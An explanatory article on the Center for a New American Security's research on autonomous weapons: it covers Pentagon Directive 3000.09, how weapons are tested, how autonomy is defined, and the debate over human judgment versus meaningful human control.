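# The Center for a New American Security on Testing Military AI and Autonomy in Weapons

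## CNAS, the Pentagon's testing system and the directive on autonomy

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that publishes research on defence and foreign policy. Since 2015 it has published a series of papers on how weapons that choose their own targets fail, how the military should test them, and how much control people should keep over them. The US Department of Defense has had its own policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", since 2012. The papers and the directive are hard to separate because some of the same people produced both.

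An executive order of September 2025 gave the Department of Defense the secondary designation "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon order that binds the armed services and defence agencies but not private firms or other countries. The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, along with some less autonomous ones. It aims to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. All weapons under the directive need testing, and some autonomous ones also need approval from senior officials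 before development and again before fielding.

### Who pays for CNAS

CNAS presents itself as bipartisan, and former officials from administrations of both parties lead its work. It lists its donors publicly, grouped by size of gift. The table shows the main donors for October 2022 to September 2023.

| Type of donor | $500,000 and above | $100,000 to $499,999 | $25,000 to $99,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
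| Defence contractors | Northrop Grumman | Lockheed Martin, RTX | Boeing, BAE Systems, General Dynamics, L3Harris, Elbit Systems of America |
| Technology firms | – | Google.org, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta, Qualcomm | Intel, Apple |
| US government bodies | An Air Force office for commercial and economic analysis | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Office of Net Assessment |
| Foreign governments | – | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Australia, Britain, Germany, Norway |
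| Foundations | Open Philanthropy | Open Society, Carnegie, Hewlett, Smith Richardson | Markle |

InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reports that from 2019 to 2023 CNAS received about $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors, $4 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments. InfluenceWatch belongs to the conservative Capital Research Center and is unsympathetic to CNAS, but CNAS's own list makes totals of this size plausible.

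CNAS's list gives no purpose for most corporate gifts. The AI grants that are easiest to trace come from foundations. The Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* records a two-year grant in September 2018 for a project on AI and international security. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists a 2024 grant of $1,918,660 for "AI policy and governance" from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

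Critics have documented cases in which CNAS's advice matched its donors' interests. The Revolving Door Project's *American Primacy On The Menu For Big Industry Donors At CNAS*, which Responsible Statecraft (2021) also carried, describes a CNAS paper that urged the military to spend tens of billions of dollars on additional B-21 bombers. The paper did not disclose that Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21, was among CNAS's largest donors. The same critics point to a 2009 report that praised private military contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan while CNAS was taking money from some of them.

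CNAS responds that it keeps sole editorial control and names its donors every year. It also takes no institutional positions, so each of its papers on autonomous weapons represents only its writers' views.

The bomber case counts against CNAS, but its work on testing is a different kind of advice. Longer and stricter weapons testing takes contractors more time and money, so Northrop Grumman seems unlikely to pay for a recommendation to do it. The premise behind the recommendation suits contractors better. CNAS mostly examines how the United States can field autonomous weapons safely, and a donor that builds weapons has good reason to prefer that question to whether anyone should field them at all.

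### The authors and their government posts

Five people did most of the work. Paul Scharre, who became CNAS's director of studies, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. He and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote CNAS's two 2015 papers on autonomy. By 2022 Horowitz was director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and was responsible for updating the directive, according to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

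Robert Work ran CNAS before serving as deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, and he later wrote for CNAS on principles for using autonomous weapons in combat. Ashton Carter and Kathleen Hicks held the same post when Carter issued the directive in 2012 and Hicks approved the new version in 2023. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied the crews of the Patriot air-defence system. He is the only one of the five authors who focused more on operators than on policy.

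Josh Wallin, the youngest of the group in this field, is a computer scientist. According to CNAS, he worked as a software engineer and then as a technology fellow on the Joint Staff, which serves the Pentagon's top officers. He wrote CNAS's 2025 reports on testing AI-enabled systems.

This history gives the papers detail that outsiders would struggle to match. Scharre (2023) points out in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new directive, that the Pentagon's purchasing process previously had no step at which anyone had to ask whether a weapon needed review. Someone reading only the old directive would not have noticed this gap.

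Much of CNAS's account of the directive comes from people with a stake in its reputation. When Horowitz told an interviewer in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" was still sound, he was judging a policy whose lead drafter had been his co-author. Allen reached much the same conclusion at CSIS, but he had written for CNAS a few years earlier. Few people know this policy well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

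Scharre does point out where the directive became looser. He notes that testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement, and that some supervised autonomous weapons no longer have to be located with people who could shut them off by hand. Anyone can check these points against the public directive. Whether it requires enough testing is a judgement, and on that question test records and outside critics should count for more than the drafters' views.

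CNAS's access to the Pentagon has probably shrunk since then. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had decided to freeze out think tanks, days after pulling its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum. In the memo *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), the Pentagon cancelled officers' fellowships at universities such as Harvard and at think tanks including CSIS and Brookings. A former CNAS author is unlikely to be in charge of the next version of the directive.

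### How the Pentagon tests a weapon

Test and evaluation means running a system under controlled or realistic conditions and judging the results against what it must do. It is done alongside verification, which means checking whether the engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification meets the real need.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that Allen uses as an example of an autonomous weapon, could pass verification and still fail validation. In its autonomous mode it loiters over an area for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match its onboard library of enemy radars, and attacks the source. To verify such a drone, engineers could switch on some emitters that are in the library and some that are not, and count how often it responds correctly. Even if it got a perfect score, they would still have to validate whether "emits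 a signal in the library" is a good enough stand-in for "is an enemy radar that the commander wants destroyed". If a neutral country operates the same model of radar nearby, a drone that meets its specification exactly could attack that country's radar.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as intended for a stated task under stated conditions. If a missile hits its target in 95 of 100 trials over a desert, those trials are evidence of its reliability there, but much weaker evidence of its reliability over a crowded harbour where an enemy is jamming the signal. Assurance is the broader term for the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system. It usually consists mostly of test results, but it can also include analysis of the design and limits on where and how the military may use the weapon.

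A weapon goes through testing in two main stages:

1. In developmental testing, engineers test the system while they are still building it. They start with components and simulations and move on to prototypes on a test range. The purpose is to find faults while they are cheap to fix.
2. In operational testing, ordinary military users run the system under realistic conditions, often against people who play the enemy. Each service has its own operational test organisation, separate from the office that is buying the weapon.

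The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' operational testing. Congress created the office in 1983, partly because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own purchases. The director is a civilian whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. For major programmes, the director approves the operational test plan and, after the testing, reports to the secretary of defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate, whether the weapon is effective (it does its job in the hands of typical crews) and whether it is suitable (those crews can maintain it, supply it and operate it safely). The director cannot veto a purchase, so the office's influence comes from its independent reports to Congress.

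Directive 3000.09 gives some offices in this system additional duties for autonomous weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing of these weapons, with particular attention to unintended engagements. The 2023 version also directs the under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It further requires the under secretary to arrange, with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the services, for monitoring after a weapon enters service to detect when changes in the software or the battlefield call for new tests.

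The Pentagon's testers had begun working on the problem well before that. On its page *Autonomous Systems*, the Department of War describes workshops on testing these systems in 2015, 2019 and 2022, and a guidebook planned for 2024. The main difficulty it names is the removal of the human operator. With an ordinary weapon, a trained operator deals with whatever the designers did not foresee, so testers can leave much of that to the operator's training. Without an operator, the tests have to cover those decisions too.

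The planned guidebook lists several methods for doing so. One is runtime assurance, in which a simpler, better-understood monitor tracks the system in operation and intervenes when it leaves safe limits. Another is to mix real vehicles with simulated ones, so that testers can stage encounters that would be too dangerous or expensive with real vehicles alone.

### What a learning system is

The Harpy needs no machine learning. People wrote its rules and filled its library, so an engineer can find out why it attacked by looking up the signal that matched. To build a learning system, developers instead collect many examples, such as images labeled "tank" or "truck", and run a learning algorithm over them. The algorithm adjusts a great many numbers inside the program until the program's answers fit the labels. The finished program is called a model, and nobody wrote the rules it uses to tell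 a tank from a truck.

Testers cannot find a fault in a machine learning system by reading through its rules, and Scharre notes that deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent progress, often have problems with transparency and explainability. Testers must also watch for distribution shift, which occurs when conditions in use differ from those in the training or test data. A model trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow, even though nothing in it has broken.

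As Allen explains, developers update a model by retraining it on new data that better reflects the current battlefield. Performance can drop if they wait too long, but each round of training produces a somewhat different program, so the old test results no longer fully apply.

Scharre dates the start of the deep learning boom to 2012, the year of the first directive, whose definitions do not mention machine learning. The 2023 version partly fills this gap. It requires that relevant personnel be able to understand and audit the technologies and data sources, and that AI in weapons be consistent with the Pentagon's five AI Ethical Principles of 2020. One of these principles calls for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses" throughout a system's life.

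In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. That deadline passed on 3 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in detail on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons on 2 December and mentioned no new directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by then, so the 2023 text is still the version to read.

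### Main texts and events, 2012 to 2026

- 21 November 2012: Ashton Carter, deputy secretary of defense, issues Directive 3000.09.
- February 2015: CNAS publishes *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Scharre and Horowitz.
- March 2015: CNAS publishes *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, by Horowitz and Scharre.
- February 2016: CNAS publishes Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.
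- January 2017: CNAS publishes Hawley's *Patriot Wars*.
- 21 February 2020: the Pentagon adopts its AI Ethical Principles.
- April 2021: CNAS publishes Work's principles for the combat use of weapons with autonomous functions.
- 25 January 2023: the Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09.
- 6 February 2023: CNAS publishes Scharre's annotated copy of the new directive.
- March 2025: CNAS publishes Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, on testing AI and autonomous systems.
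- Later in 2025: CNAS publishes Wallin's *Lessons in Learning*.
- February and March 2026: the Pentagon takes coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.
- 5 June 2026: President Trump orders an updated directive within 90 days.
- 30 September 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

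## What counts as an autonomous weapon

The approvals a weapon needs under Directive 3000.09 depend mostly on whether a person or the weapon picks the target. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explain why they define autonomous weapons by this distinction and not by how sophisticated the weapon is. Scharre helped draft the directive, so the paper is partly a defence of the Pentagon's definitions, but it supplies reasoning that the directive leaves out.

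### Three meanings of "autonomy"

In its simplest form, autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Scharre and Horowitz argue that debates about it go wrong because people use the word for three separate properties:

- The machine's relationship to the person in charge. Some machines stop and wait for instructions, some run while a person watches and can step in, and some run with nobody able to step in.
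- The machine's complexity. People tend to call a mechanical thermostat "automatic", a programmable one "automated" and one that learns "autonomous", though no clear boundary separates these labels.
- The task. A self-driving car steers itself while its passenger still picks the destination, so it is autonomous for driving and not for deciding where to go.

A machine's complexity, its independence from people and the risk of its task can vary separately. A mine and a toaster both use a simple switch and work without a person once set, but their risks are very different. Scharre and Horowitz therefore reject ranking machines by a single set of "levels" of autonomy, as did the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, in 2012. They ask instead which task the machine performs alone.

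For weapons, the Center singles out the task of selecting and engaging specific targets. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon engages only targets that the person has decided on. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon picks targets itself while the person monitors it and can stop it. If nobody can monitor or stop it, people are "out of the loop".

Using machine learning does not affect which category a weapon falls into. A missile that plans its own route, avoids defences and uses image recognition to confirm that it has found the right tank is semi-autonomous if a person chose that tank, but the Harpy, which has only a simple library of radar signals, is autonomous.

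Autonomous weapons also vary in how dangerous they are. Scharre and Horowitz list other features that affect the risk, including whether the weapon moves, how large an area it covers, whether it targets objects or people, and how much it can destroy. A malfunctioning autonomous bomber could do far more harm than a malfunctioning autonomous gun fixed to a border post.

### Choosing a target and homing on one

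Weapons have steered themselves toward targets since the Second World War. The German Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and turned toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz do not count the torpedo as autonomous, because the submarine's crew had already found a ship and fired at it, and the microphones only corrected the aim.

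CNAS contrasts this with a loitering munition, which flies a search pattern until it finds something to attack. Its best illustration compares two weapons that both destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A crew that fires it without a particular radar in mind will almost certainly waste it. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search. Its crew needs to know only that enemy radars may be somewhere in the area.

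The Harpy differs from the missile in how long and how widely it can search, and therefore in what the person launching it has to know. Its sensor need not be any better. Scharre and Sayler (2016) similarly write in *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* that people would program and launch future autonomous weapons, which could then select their own targets over a wide area.

Some critics replied that a homing missile's seeker also "selects" a target. Scharre and Horowitz answered that autonomous weapons would then have existed for nearly 75 years and the debate would be a fuss about nothing. Their answer assumes that autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, do not yet exist, an assumption they adopted before defining any terms. It keeps attention on what is new, but it also rules out the possibility that a weapon in wide use already gives people too little control.

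Scharre and Horowitz's distinction is also weak because search time is a matter of degree, and they give no figure at which homing becomes searching. Four and a half minutes is clearly different from 2.7 hours, but a missile that could circle for 20 minutes before locking on would be hard to classify.

### The definitions in the directive

The 2023 version kept the core of the 2012 definitions. The table pairs these definitions with the "loop" terms the Congressional Research Service uses to explain them.

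| Category | Definition in the 2023 directive | Human role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Out of the loop | Harpy |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop | Aegis ship defence in automatic mode |
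| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator selected | In the loop | Fire-and-forget missile |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. The directive applies to non-lethal as well as lethal force, so the Pentagon's term is broader than the common phrase "lethal autonomous weapon". The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons.

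Semi-autonomous weapons may attack "specific target groups" as well as single targets, but the directive did not define that phrase until 2023. A manufacturer could have argued that "all enemy tanks of this model" was a specific group. A weapon that searched a wide area for such tanks would then have counted as semi-autonomous and avoided review by senior officials.

The 2023 version of the directive defines a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the new directive, because the old phrase had caused considerable confusion over how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon could have. He is probably right, since almost any weapon could have fitted the semi-autonomous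 definition without a limit on the size of the group.

### What the directive does not cover

The directive excludes seven kinds of system:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone without weapons
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

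An unguided shell is not an autonomous weapon because it does not select a target, and neither is a munition guided by hand, because the operator keeps control of it. Mines are a less obvious exclusion, since a mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. Scharre and Horowitz argue that mines can be left out of the debate because they are simple and stay in place, so the people who laid them know where they are, even if they do not know who or what will set them off.

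That defence fails for one type, the encapsulated torpedo mine, which releases a torpedo to track down a passing ship. Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine, yet the directive excludes "mines" without qualification. The gap has had little practical effect in the United States, which had retired its mines of this type by 2015. Russia and China still had one in service at that time.

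The cyber exclusion is broader. Software that picked its own targets on an enemy network and disabled them would need no review under the directive, even if the damage were severe, though other Pentagon rules may apply.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, although the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones.

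### Four hard cases

Suppose a pilot launches a fire-and-forget missile at enemy aircraft beyond visual range, relying on radar data, speed, altitude and friend-or-foe signals to choose them. The missile, which the pilot cannot call back, flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and attacks whatever fits its parameters. The directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen aircraft are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

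The classification therefore depends partly on how crews behave. If a pilot fired the same missile into a patch of sky without picking out an aircraft, no person would have selected what it hit. Engineers who tested only the missile could not tell which category a given shot belonged to.

The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system and the Army's Patriot can operate with different degrees of autonomy. In an automatic mode, they engage incoming threats that meet criteria people set in advance, while operators watch and can halt the systems. This makes them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such defences or were developing them.

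Supervision may not work in the time available. The directive's definition requires that operators be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the next one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that people in that position are in practice out of the loop. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, so the concern is real. Placing a weapon in this category shows that operators have a way to stop it, but doesn't show that they could do so in time.

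A loitering munition that searches for and attacks any tank of one model is now the easiest of the four cases to classify. The 2023 definition explicitly excludes "a particular model of tank" from specific target groups, so the munition is an autonomous weapon regardless of its accuracy.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a harder case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The weapons were semi-autonomous at launch because a person had selected a specific group of tanks. According to the article, it is unclear whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

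One test is whether the drones can distinguish a tank in the original formation from any other tank of the same model. If a sensor has tracked each vehicle since the commander picked the formation, the drones are still attacking the chosen group. If they recognise only the model, they are attacking a type of target, which the definition excludes.

The directive also requires weapons to complete engagements within time, place and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from an operator. A swarm that has lost its formation should probably do one or the other. But if the enemy is jamming radio links, the operator may be unreachable, and the swarm would then have to break off.

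The last case is a drone that could engage targets on its own but whose users do not let it do so. Just Security's example is the Altius 600 and 700, made by the American defence firm Anduril. These drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

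The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and as semi-autonomous if its makers or users "intended" it to engage only targets an operator selected. Because one definition depends on ability and the other on purpose, a drone that can select and engage targets itself but is restricted to an operator's choices could meet both. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz had proposed using "intended" in both definitions, which would have removed the overlap, but the 2023 directive kept "can".

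Whether a weapon needs senior review depends mostly on its intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids this review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre summarises the rule more strictly, saying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. Under the actual wording, a programme office could argue that a drone able to operate autonomously needs no review because nobody intends to use it that way.

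That argument matters because people can change their intentions more easily than they can change a machine. Just Security describes a case from Libya. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, government forces there used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says that a person carries out the drone's precision strikes. Even if the manufacturer is right, outsiders could not settle the matter by examining the drone.

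### The 2026 proposals to redefine autonomy

The June 2026 presidential order to update the directive reopened these questions. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon tighten its definitions but keep their structure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that "autonomous weapon system" should include the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

Just Security considers the existing distinction, based on who selects the target, usable but incomplete. Officials, companies and activists use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, and contractors choose whichever label wins contracts. The article argues that Congress and the public need a shared vocabulary to oversee these weapons, and that governments need one to negotiate about them. It recommends that the Pentagon explain how the definitions apply to current weapons, state how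 narrow a "specific target group" must be, and decide how to classify newer uses of AI.

A few published examples of edge cases would help Congress and the public, who do not take part in the Pentagon's internal discussions, and would have little downside. Inside the Pentagon, there is a persuasive case for handling edge cases as they come up. A working group set up in 2023 advises the services on whether a particular weapon needs senior review, and its members can look at the actual design and planned use. A long list of published examples would go out of date and show contractors how to narrowly avoid review.

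Just Security's claim that no overhaul is necessary has a different weakness. The article admits that it is unclear where the policy places AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. It also suggests that autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon. If that happens, better examples of target groups will not be enough, because the directive would be classifying individual weapons instead of the network.

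CSIS reads the directive as defining autonomous weapons by the operator's role in targeting, not by what the system is made of. It argues that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike can already select and engage targets in the directive's sense, and will soon do so without a person in the loop. CSIS concludes that this software is an autonomous weapon system in its own right, and that a definition limited to the drone would exclude the software making the lethal decision from the rules on testing and accountability.

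The CSIS argument is sound, within limits. The 2012 directive defined target selection as determining that someone or something should engage a given target, and software can do that just as a missile can. Scharre and Horowitz also wrote in 2015 that a "weapon system" includes the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links, even when these sit on different platforms. On that reading, software that sends a drone against a tank no person picked is already part of an autonomous weapon system, so CSIS is asking for a clarification.

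The clarification is useful because of the directive's exclusions. A programme office could describe targeting software as a planning tool rather than a weapon, and a drone that finds targets for other weapons as an unarmed platform. Each component might then escape review, even though together they selected and attacked a target without an operator.

However, CSIS's argument about targeting software does not justify the scope it proposes. It says the new scope would include any software agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that summarises intelligence reports or schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill, but it does not select or engage targets. If every such program needed senior approval, reviews would stall or become a formality.

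The evidence that software already selects targets is also thinner than the argument suggests. CSIS's main example is Delta, the Ukrainian software that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, keeps drones from colliding and streams live video. CSIS itself says that a typical strike still involves a drone pilot and a commander who decides whether to engage, and that the software will "eventually" handle autonomous decisions across the whole process. CSIS also calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" while stating that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. The two claims are consistent only if "end-to-end" means more than selecting and engaging targets, such as planning the route and navigating without GPS. Scharre and Horowitz had warned about this kind of shift in meaning.

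Still, waiting until the software selects targets on its own would be a mistake, because the Pentagon is building the systems now. In March 2026 it made the Maven Smart System, its targeting and intelligence software, a formal programme. Vincent reports that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. That makes shared control software more likely.

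A narrower change would address most of CSIS's concern without going too far. The directive could state that a weapon system includes any software that assigns weapons to targets, and apply its existing definitions to the whole system. The system would be semi-autonomous if a person picks each target or specific target group, and autonomous if the software can pick them and launch an attack without further human intervention, even if every drone it commands only flies to the coordinates it receives. This would also address part of Just Security's concern about networks of platforms, but it would not settle how much thought a person must give to a target proposed by software before the choice counts as the person's own.

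## Human judgment over the use of force

There are two competing standards for how much a person must contribute to an attack. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while treaty campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

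### What the directive asks of designers and operators

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, requires engineers to design weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate judgment. A weapon meets this design requirement by leaving people enough room to judge. A separate clause requires the people who use the weapon to act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment.

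The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not require a person in the loop. It lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets. A commander who launches a Harpy drone toward an area that may hold enemy radars could therefore exercise an appropriate level of judgment without knowing of a particular radar. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, wrote in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that some readers wrongly believe the directive requires a person in or on the loop throughout an engagement.

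The directive comes closest to requiring a stop button where it repeats the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles. One principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not specify that a person must be able to do this while the weapon is in flight. A programme office could argue that a drone complies if its own software breaks off the attack when it detects a fault.

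The directive is more specific about controls and displays. The interface between operator and machine must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take
- give transparent feedback on the system's status
- provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

Suppose an air-defence crew is watching an unidentified aircraft approach. In one mode, the system holds fire until someone presses a button, and in another it fires unless someone stops it. A crew member who confuses the two modes could wait for more information and let the system shoot down a friendly aircraft. A good display would always show whether the crew or the system acts next, and would warn the crew of faults such as a failed friend-or-foe receiver. A clear procedure would let them leave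 the automatic mode quickly.

These rules do not limit how many weapons one person may supervise, set a minimum time for the operator to react, or require the display to show why the system picked a target. Another clause calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people need not be the operators. A clear display helps only if the operator is paying attention, and Hawley's research on Patriot crews gives reason to doubt that operators will be.

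### Testing the idea against older weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group, which used it in a 2013 report on UK policy. By May 2014 it had become a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, although there was no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015).

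They start with a case, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which control is clearly missing. A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, knowing nothing about the targets or the consequences. The example shows that putting a person in the loop does not by itself create control. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes without looking at the evidence is in much the same position.

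The primer compares two existing definitions, one from Article 36 and one from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. The table lists them beside the definition that Horowitz and Scharre proposed.

| | Article 36 (2013) | Committee for Robot Arms Control (2014) | Horowitz and Scharre (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate information on the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why an object is a suggested target | Full awareness of the target area, and the ability to react to changes there | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful |
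| Decision | A positive action by a person starts the attack | Active thought, with enough time to deliberate | An informed, conscious decision about using the weapon |
| Stopping the attack | No requirement | A means to suspend or abort it rapidly | No requirement |
| Other elements | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable | None | Design, testing and training that ensure effective control |

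Horowitz and Scharre reject the committee's version because long-accepted weapons would fail it. A catapult crew never had full awareness of the target area and could not call back a stone after throwing it. They argue that a definition almost no weapon in history could meet cannot explain what is new about autonomy. They also expect governments to refuse any definition that outlaws weapons they already use without controversy.

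Horowitz and Scharre then look for what accepted uses of force have in common. A soldier storming a building may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter. A pilot firing beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. A pilot bombing a pre-planned target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did so earlier. Operators of automatic ship and base defences set the rules, switch the system on and watch it. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that in each case people make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful and understand how their weapon will behave. They base their three elements on this, along with their view that people can have meaningful control over a missile they cannot recall.

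The method is partly circular because it assumes that people had meaningful control over the weapons that armies accepted, then uses those weapons to define meaningful control. This is reasonable advice on what governments will sign, but a weaker argument about what control requires, since acceptance can change. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before more than 100 countries signed a ban in 1997.

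The comparison with thrown stones is also limited because a stone lands within seconds, so little changes between the decision and the impact. A Harpy can search for hours, long enough for civilians to move in beside the radar. Being able to abort therefore matters much more for the Harpy, and a test based on old weapons will tend to reject requirements that only new weapons need. Horowitz and Scharre had themselves stressed search time in their paper a month earlier.

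The primer counts supervised defences, which include the Patriot, among the weapons over which operators have "effective control". But a footnote cites the Patriot's 2003 attacks on friendly aircraft as a real case of the "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody answers for it. If both are right, operators can have effective control over a class of weapon that still produces the failure meaningful human control was supposed to prevent. For these systems, preventing that failure probably depends mostly on the third element, which covers design, testing and training.

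Horowitz and Scharre do not say whether people must exercise control when a commander sets the rules of engagement, when an officer orders a particular attack, or when engineers design the weapon. Article 36 wants control over individual attacks. It allows one attack to include several targets, but holds that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought. A Harpy that dives into a single radar might meet this standard, but a drone that circles a city all day with four missiles probably would not. Because Horowitz and Scharre leave the level of control open, their primer cannot settle whether either weapon is acceptable.

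In its April 2015 statement to the UN talks, CNAS (2015) offered the three elements to describe how people control weapons that are not autonomous. It took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it.

In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) argued that technology was moving too fast for rules based on what machines could do at the time. He described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and, after three days, beat its predecessor by 100 games to none. He instead asked delegates to imagine having any technology they wanted and decide which choices in war they would still leave to people, and why.

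The question separates two kinds of objection. Someone who worries only about mistakes should be willing to hand over targeting once machines make fewer of them. Someone who believes only a moral agent should decide to kill would still want a person to decide, however accurate the machine. Scharre added that the choice between "meaningful", "appropriate" and "necessary", or between "judgment" and "control", mattered less than the reasons behind it. Governments have given the wording more weight. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in the talks.

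### Work's principles for combat

In his 2021 paper, Work proposed seven principles for using these weapons because he thought the directive did not explain how a person's decision to use a weapon connects to what the weapon does afterwards. Under these principles, a human chain of command must oversee every use. Only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill, and they cannot transfer responsibility for it to a machine. They must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving and investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

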